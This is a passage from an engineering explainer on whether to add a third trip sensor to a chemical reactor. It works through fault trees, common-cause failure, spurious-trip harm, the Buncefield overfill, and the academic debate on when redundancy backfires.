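| The sensors fail | OR: P1 and P2 fail separately (an AND gate), or one cause disables both | 0.00053 |
| The logic unit fails | None | 0.0001 |
| The feed valve sticks open | None | 0.004 |

The valve accounts for 86 per cent of the total. A third sensor would lower the sensors' share by about 0.00009 and improve the whole system by only 2 per cent. Engineers who want a more reliable trip should therefore look at the valve first. The logic unit and valve are the same in every sensor arrangement, so the comparisons below omit them.

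An event tree works forwards from a starting event to its possible outcomes. The reactor needs two, one for demands and one for spurious trips. Assume that every missed trip causes harm and that one spurious trip in 1,000 does. With two sensors and 0.1 demands a year, the harmful branches are:

| Starting event | Times a year | What goes wrong next | Probability | Harmful events per million years |
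|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.1 | Both sensors fail to respond | 0.00053 | 53 |
| Spurious trip | 0.088 | The shutdown or restart causes harm | 0.001 | 88 |

Most of the harm comes from trips that nobody needed. (Trips that the reactor does need carry a shutdown risk too, but it is practically the same in every arrangement.)

### The standard formulas

Each sensor has 2 dangerous failures per million hours, or one in 57 years. These failures stay hidden until the yearly test. If *λ* is the failure rate and *τ* is the time between tests, the chance that a sensor has failed grows from zero just after a test to *λτ*, or 0.0175, just before the next. The average over the year is *λτ*/2, or 0.0088.

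For two independent sensors, the chance that both have failed by time *t* is (*λt*)², which averages (*λτ*)²/3 over the year. Multiplying the two sensors' average failure probabilities instead gives (*λτ*)²/4, which is too low because both sensors are most likely to be out of action late in the year. Lundteigen and Rausand warn about this error in fault trees in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*. They correct it by multiplying by 4/3 for two sensors, and the same rule gives a factor of 2 for three. In *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, they explain the divisors by the average time each sensor is out of action, which is half the test interval for the first to fail, a third for the second and a quarter for the third.

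Sensors can also fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. The usual allowance is the beta factor, *β*, the share of a sensor's dangerous failures that disable all the sensors at once. (It has nothing to do with the miss probability *β* in the sequential test.) With *β* at 5 per cent, the standard approximations give:

| Arrangement | Formula | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
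| One sensor | *λτ*/2 | 0.0088 |
| 1 out of 2 | ((1 − *β*)*λτ*)²/3 + *βλτ*/2 | 0.00053 |
| 1 out of 3 | ((1 − *β*)*λτ*)³/4 + *βλτ*/2 | 0.00044 |
| 2 out of 3 | ((1 − *β*)*λτ*)² + *βλτ*/2 | 0.00072 |

A 2-out-of-3 system fails if both sensors in any of its three pairs fail, so its first term is three times that of a 1-out-of-2 system.

The slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) give the longer formulas from the international standard for safety systems. They separate failures that the equipment detects itself from hidden ones, and include repair time. If all dangerous failures are hidden and repairs are quick, the longer formulas reduce to the ones above.

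The second sensor makes a missed trip about 16 times less likely, while the third cuts the remaining probability by only 17 per cent. The common-cause term is 0.00044 in every arrangement with more than one sensor and makes up nearly all of the 1-out-of-3 figure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA presentation, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the failure probability below the common-cause part, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually gains little.

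### Adding the harm from spurious trips

Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that the standard's term for a failure that causes a spurious trip is "safe failure". The name is misleading if a shutdown can hurt someone.

Each sensor sends 5 spurious signals per million hours, or 0.044 a year. If any sensor can trip the reactor alone, each added sensor increases the number of spurious trips. In a 2-out-of-3 system, two sensors must send spurious signals at the same time to cause a trip. If technicians clear a spurious signal within 8 hours, independent signals coincide about once in 95,000 years. Shared causes trip the reactor more often. If 5 per cent of spurious signals affect all three sensors, they cause 0.0022 trips a year.

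The last two columns give harmful events per million years of operation.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips a year | Harm at 0.1 demands a year | Harm at 1 demand a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.044 | 920 | 8,804 |
| 1 out of 2 | 0.088 | 141 | 618 |
| 1 out of 3 | 0.131 | 175 | **571** |
| 2 out of 3 | 0.002 | **74** | 717 |

At 0.1 demands a year, adding a third sensor that can trip the reactor alone makes the plant less safe, because it prevents 9 missed trips per million years but adds 44 harmful shutdowns. Using the same sensor in a 2-out-of-3 arrangement nearly halves the harm. At one demand a year, a third sensor that can act alone prevents 91 missed trips per million years, and 1-out-of-3 becomes the best arrangement.

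The best way to wire a third sensor changes at about 0.47 demands a year. The two demand rates in the table differ only in whether the owner takes credit for the drift monitor, so the best wiring depends on how far the owner trusts that separate software. If the owner takes credit only for simple rules, the rate is 0.41 a year. The three arrangements with more than one sensor then all give between 295 and 312 harmful events per million years, so the choice between them makes little difference.

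Even at one demand a year, 1 out of 3 is only 8 per cent better than 1 out of 2, a difference of one harmful event in about 21,000 years. The inputs to the calculation are uncertain by much more than that.

### Changing the assumptions

Only the ratio of the demand rate to the harm per spurious trip affects the ranking. If one spurious trip in 10,000 causes harm, instead of one in 1,000, the ranking changes at 0.047 demands a year, and 1 out of 3 is best at both demand rates. If one in 100 causes harm, 2 out of 3 is best at both.

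Greater severity has the same effect as more frequent demands. A runaway reaction could be far worse than an accident during a restart. If the owner counts it as ten times as bad, 1 out of 3 is best even at 0.1 demands a year. A relief valve has the opposite effect. If it prevents harm in nine out of ten missed trips, one demand a year counts as 0.1.

Changing *β* alters the amount of harm a great deal but leaves the order of the arrangements the same.

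| *β* | Demands a year | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 106 | 140 | 39 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 141 | 175 | 74 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 269 | 307 | 204 |
| 1% | 1 | 275 | 220 | 389 |
| 5% | 1 | 618 | 571 | 717 |
| 20% | 1 | 1,905 | 1,884 | 1,957 |

When *β* is 20 per cent and the reactor has one demand a year, the three arrangements differ by at most 4 per cent. Engineers who suspect their sensors share many weaknesses would gain far more by removing those weaknesses than by changing the number of sensors.

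How the formulas use *β* matters more to the choice of arrangement than its value does. The plain beta factor assumes that a shared cause always disables every sensor, but a bad batch or a careless calibration may affect only two of three sensors. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) describes a Norwegian method, used mainly in the oil and gas industry, that allows for this by multiplying *β* by 0.5 for 1 out of 3 and by 2 for 2 out of 3. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) also doubles the common-cause term for 2 out of 3.

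With these factors, and the same doubling for shared spurious signals, 2 out of 3 is still best at 0.1 demands a year, with 120 harmful events per million years compared with 141 for 1 out of 2 and 153 for 1 out of 3. But 1 out of 3 now becomes safer than 2 out of 3 at about 0.14 demands a year instead of 0.47. At one demand a year, 1 out of 3 gives 352 harmful events per million years, while 2 out of 3 gives 1,157. The Norwegian factors seem more realistic than the plain beta factor, so an owner who takes little credit for the monitor has a stronger case for 1 out of 3 than the main table suggests.

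Good values for *β* are hard to find. Jones puts common-cause failures at typically a tenth of all failures. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives beta factors and checklists for particular kinds of equipment from operating experience. According to *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), the records behind such figures are sparse, and the resulting estimates are generic and slow to reflect new equipment or better maintenance.

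Bui and colleagues tried to fill the gap by simulating cracks in an oil-line coupling on two emergency diesel generators. Industry data suggested that 1.4 per cent of failure events disable both generators, while the simulation gave 0.2 per cent for this one mechanism. The coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded failures, so the combined estimate fell by 1.6 per cent. The more useful result for a chemical plant is that most of the uncertainty came from the chance that technicians would repair the coupling badly, and much less came from the physics of the crack.

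### Buncefield

The formulas assume that each test finds every hidden failure and leaves the sensor working, but testing at the Buncefield fuel depot in England left a safety switch disabled.

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. The tank had a level gauge with three alarms, and a separate high-level switch that was meant to close the inlet valves automatically. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the official account of the causes, at 3:05 the gauge stuck. All three alarms used the gauge's reading, so none could sound. The switch also failed, and petrol began to overflow at about 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

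The switch had a lever for testing. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position, but the contractor's staff thought it was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After a test, the lever could stay in, or drop into, a position that disabled the switch. That position was only for detecting low levels, which this tank did not need.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking.

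A calculation that treated the two devices as independent would have been badly wrong here. The gauge and the switch worked in different ways and failed for different reasons, so a reviewer might have given them a low *β*. But the same contractor looked after both, and the same weak system for recording faults let both problems continue. The Competent Authority also describes how staff relied more on the switch as the gauge became unreliable, but because the switch was often disabled, they in fact depended on the gauge. Supervisors also routinely used the gauge's alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, so if no alarm sounded, the tank seemed to have room left.

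Comparing the level with the flow could have exposed the stuck gauge, because the pipeline was delivering more than 9,000 litres a minute for most of the night while the displayed level did not move. The supervisors could not see the flow rate in that pipeline. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system already had a function for detecting unexpected changes in level, but staff had not set it up correctly for Tank 912.

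After the accident, investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling, and a systematic assessment of how reliable such systems need to be. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* describes LOPA, the method that an industry and regulator task group suggested. In this simplified event tree, engineers multiply the frequency of a starting event by the failure probability of each independent layer. Engineers would not have found the missing padlock through LOPA alone.

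### What else the formulas leave out

Maintenance errors can outweigh the benefit of a third sensor. If one round of tests in 1,000 leaves all the reactor's sensors disabled until the next round, the probability of failure on demand rises by 0.001, almost twice the 0.00053 calculated for two sensors. Testing twice as often would not reduce this increase, because the mistakes would last half as long but happen twice as often. Having a second person check each sensor after its test would reduce it, and so would testing the sensors on different days with different staff.

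The calculation also omits software faults, which can disable every sensor that runs the same program. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup did the same within milliseconds, and the rocket was lost. In the reactor, a shared program with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on demand would add 0.0001 to the failure probability of every arrangement, slightly more than the third sensor removes.

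Downer also points out that redundant parts need something to manage them, such as the unit that counts the votes in a 2-out-of-3 system. If this unit fails, it can defeat all the parts it manages. Duplicating it would only create the need for another unit to manage the copies. Engineers therefore have to keep it simple and include its failures in the fault tree.

More sensors also create more alarms. Two sensors give one pair to compare, three give three pairs and four give six. If each comparison produces two false alarms a year, adding a third sensor raises the total from two to six. Each false alarm sends a technician to a protection sensor that is working properly, and each visit is another chance for the technician to leave it disabled.

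Finally, extra sensors can give people false confidence. An owner who adds a third sensor may feel able to run the reactor harder. At one demand a year, changing from 1 out of 2 to 1 out of 3 reduces the harm from 618 to 571 events per million years, but an 11 per cent rise in demands would cancel the improvement.

### Can redundancy backfire?

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader version of this argument in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on whether nuclear sites should hire more guards against terrorism. Sagan identified three ways backups can make a system less safe. An extra component can cause a failure that disables the others. People may take less care because they expect someone else to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation may overcompensate for the added safety by taking more risk.

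Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's aircraft engine example of the first problem. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures, for example those that start a fire, destroy all the other engines. If each engine has a small probability *p* of failing on a flight, an aircraft with one engine loses all its power with probability *p*. This probability falls to about 0.8*p* with two engines but rises to about 1.2*p* with three, so three engines are worse than one.

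In Sagan's example the common-cause term grows with every engine, because each one is a new source of danger to the rest, whereas in the beta-factor formulas it stays the same however many sensors the plant installs. A sensor could endanger the others by short-circuiting a power supply that they all share. If only 1 per cent of each sensor's dangerous failures disabled the others in this way, the third sensor would add 0.000088 to the probability of failure on demand, which is almost exactly the amount by which it lowers that probability under the ordinary formula.

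Sagan's example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both rubber seals in a booster joint. Managers at the company that made the booster had wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second seal. Other writers blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of small risks, so the case supports Sagan's argument but doesn't prove it.

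Reliability engineers replied that such warnings went too far. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that an earlier article in the same journal as Sagan's had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Some failures spread from one part to another, while others share an external cause, and Yellman argued that engineers need different mathematics for each. Yellman also thought that fault trees often handle both kinds poorly and that analysing events in sequence usually works better.

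In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) calculate a "redundancy–relevance boundary", which shows how much redundancy is worth having for a given share of common-cause failures. The boundary shifts when they include the cost of each extra unit. They were responding to several articles that had cast doubt on redundancy, and they conclude that general criticism of it is misguided and that engineers would do better to find and reduce the shared causes of failure.

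Both sides accept that common causes limit the value of backups. The reactor example supports both, because the second sensor is worth having by a wide margin, while the third can help or harm depending on the demand rate and the wiring. Sagan's other two mechanisms are harder to calculate because they concern people. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how strong it is in a real plant.

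Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, drew from Sagan's analysis the lesson that guards, unlike technical components, affect one another's performance. Social shirking does not affect sensors themselves, but it may affect the people who maintain and rely on them, who were part of the system at Buncefield.

### Diversity and digital controls

Most of these writers would agree that redundant parts should differ. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* shows that, in theory, deliberately different designs can fail together even less often than independent ones. Suppose half the days are wet, and sensor X fails 2 per cent of the time in wet weather and never in dry weather, while sensor Y does the reverse. Each fails 1 per cent of the time overall. If their failures were independent, both would be out of action 0.01 per cent of the time. In this example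 they never fail together, although few real sensors complement each other so completely.

Diversity also has drawbacks. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), Bao, Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory call it the primary means of dealing with common-cause failures in the digital controls of nuclear plants. They add that it makes systems more complex and error-prone, and may not address every source of failure. They write that finding the best mix of diversity and redundancy "remains a challenge".

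The method extends the fault tree to software. Analysts draw the tree for the hardware, then add the ways software could give a wrong command or pass on wrong information. They also look for single software faults that would defeat several redundant channels at once. This can show that two channels that look separate on a drawing depend on the same code. Engineers can use that result even if nobody can estimate the fault's probability.

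Estimating the probability is much harder. The laboratory's later report, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), describes a method that uses past software defects to predict how a program will fail. A researcher had to classify about 1,000 defect reports by hand, at five to ten minutes each, and some of the resulting estimates were very uncertain. For example, the estimated share of "function" defects that lead to one type of failure was 7 per cent, with an uncertainty of 291 per cent of that value. The team then tried using a language model to sort the reports more consistently.

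The 2024 report also has an appendix on control systems that contain learned models. The appendix applies a distance-based check like LADDR to the same simulated experimental reactor, and includes a case in which a temperature sensor drifts. This is a step towards including a drift monitor in a risk assessment, but the report describes its analyses as demonstrations based on limited design and testing information, so they don't justify assigning a low failure probability to the reactor's monitor.

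### Choosing what to change

An owner considering a third sensor should compare it with other ways of spending the money. The table shows this comparison for the example reactor, in harmful events per million years. The figures are based on the plain beta factor and on the assumptions that a different type of sensor lowers *β* from 5 to 1 per cent and that a narrower operating range halves the number of demands.

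| Option | 0.1 demands a year at present | 1 demand a year at present |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 with a yearly test, as now | 141 | 618 |
| Third identical sensor, any one trips | 175 | 571 |
| Third identical sensor, two must agree | 74 | 717 |
| P1 and P2, compared continuously | 131 | 526 |
| P1 and P2, tested every six months | 112 | 330 |
| P1 and a different type of sensor | 106 | 275 |
| P1 and P2 with a narrower operating range | 114 | 353 |
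| 2 out of 3, tested every six months | 31 | 290 |
| 2 out of 3, three types of sensor, tested every six months | 12 | 119 |

At one demand a year, every change that keeps two sensors does better than adding a third identical sensor. Continuously comparing P1 with P2 is probably the cheapest of these changes. It brings most of the benefit of a third sensor without the extra spurious trips, if it reveals any single failure within about a day. The comparison would miss a sensor that reads correctly at 80 °C but cannot show more than 90 °C, so the plant still needs the full test.

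Testing more often also removes much of the argument about the monitor. With six-month tests, 2 out of 3 causes less harm than 1 out of 2 or 1 out of 3 at both demand rates, so the owner no longer has to decide how much credit the monitor deserves before choosing how to wire the sensors. (With the Norwegian factors, 1 out of 3 would still be better at one demand a year.)

A reasonable procedure is as follows.

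1. Try to reduce the demands. For the reactor, this could mean a maximum feed of 55 kg/min instead of 60, or a separate cut-off that reduces the feed when the coolant flow is low. A narrower range costs production, but it works even if every calculation about the sensors is wrong.
2. Draw the fault tree for the whole trip system. If the valve or the logic unit contributes most of the failure probability, improve that part before adding sensors.
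3. Estimate the demand rate twice, once with credit for the learned monitor and once without.
4. Collect failure rates from the plant's own test records where possible, and choose a low and a high value for *β* and for the harm per spurious trip. Ask operators what has gone wrong in past shutdowns and restarts.
5. Calculate the harm for each arrangement and for the alternatives: a different type of sensor, more frequent tests and a narrower range. Repeat the calculation with the Norwegian factors.
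6. List what the formulas omit, including shared software, a shared power supply, extra alarms and mistakes during tests. Reject any option whose calculated benefit is smaller than a plausible estimate of these.
7. Prefer an option that does well at both demand rates. If none does, use the rate without credit for the monitor.
8. Before the new arrangement goes into service, have someone who did not install it confirm that every sensor can trip the reactor, and repeat that check after each test. Keep the old operating limits, so that the plant does not use up the added safety by running harder.
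9. Record every demand, spurious trip and failed test, and recalculate when the records no longer fit the estimates. Two real demands in the first year would be a strong reason to doubt a figure of 0.1.
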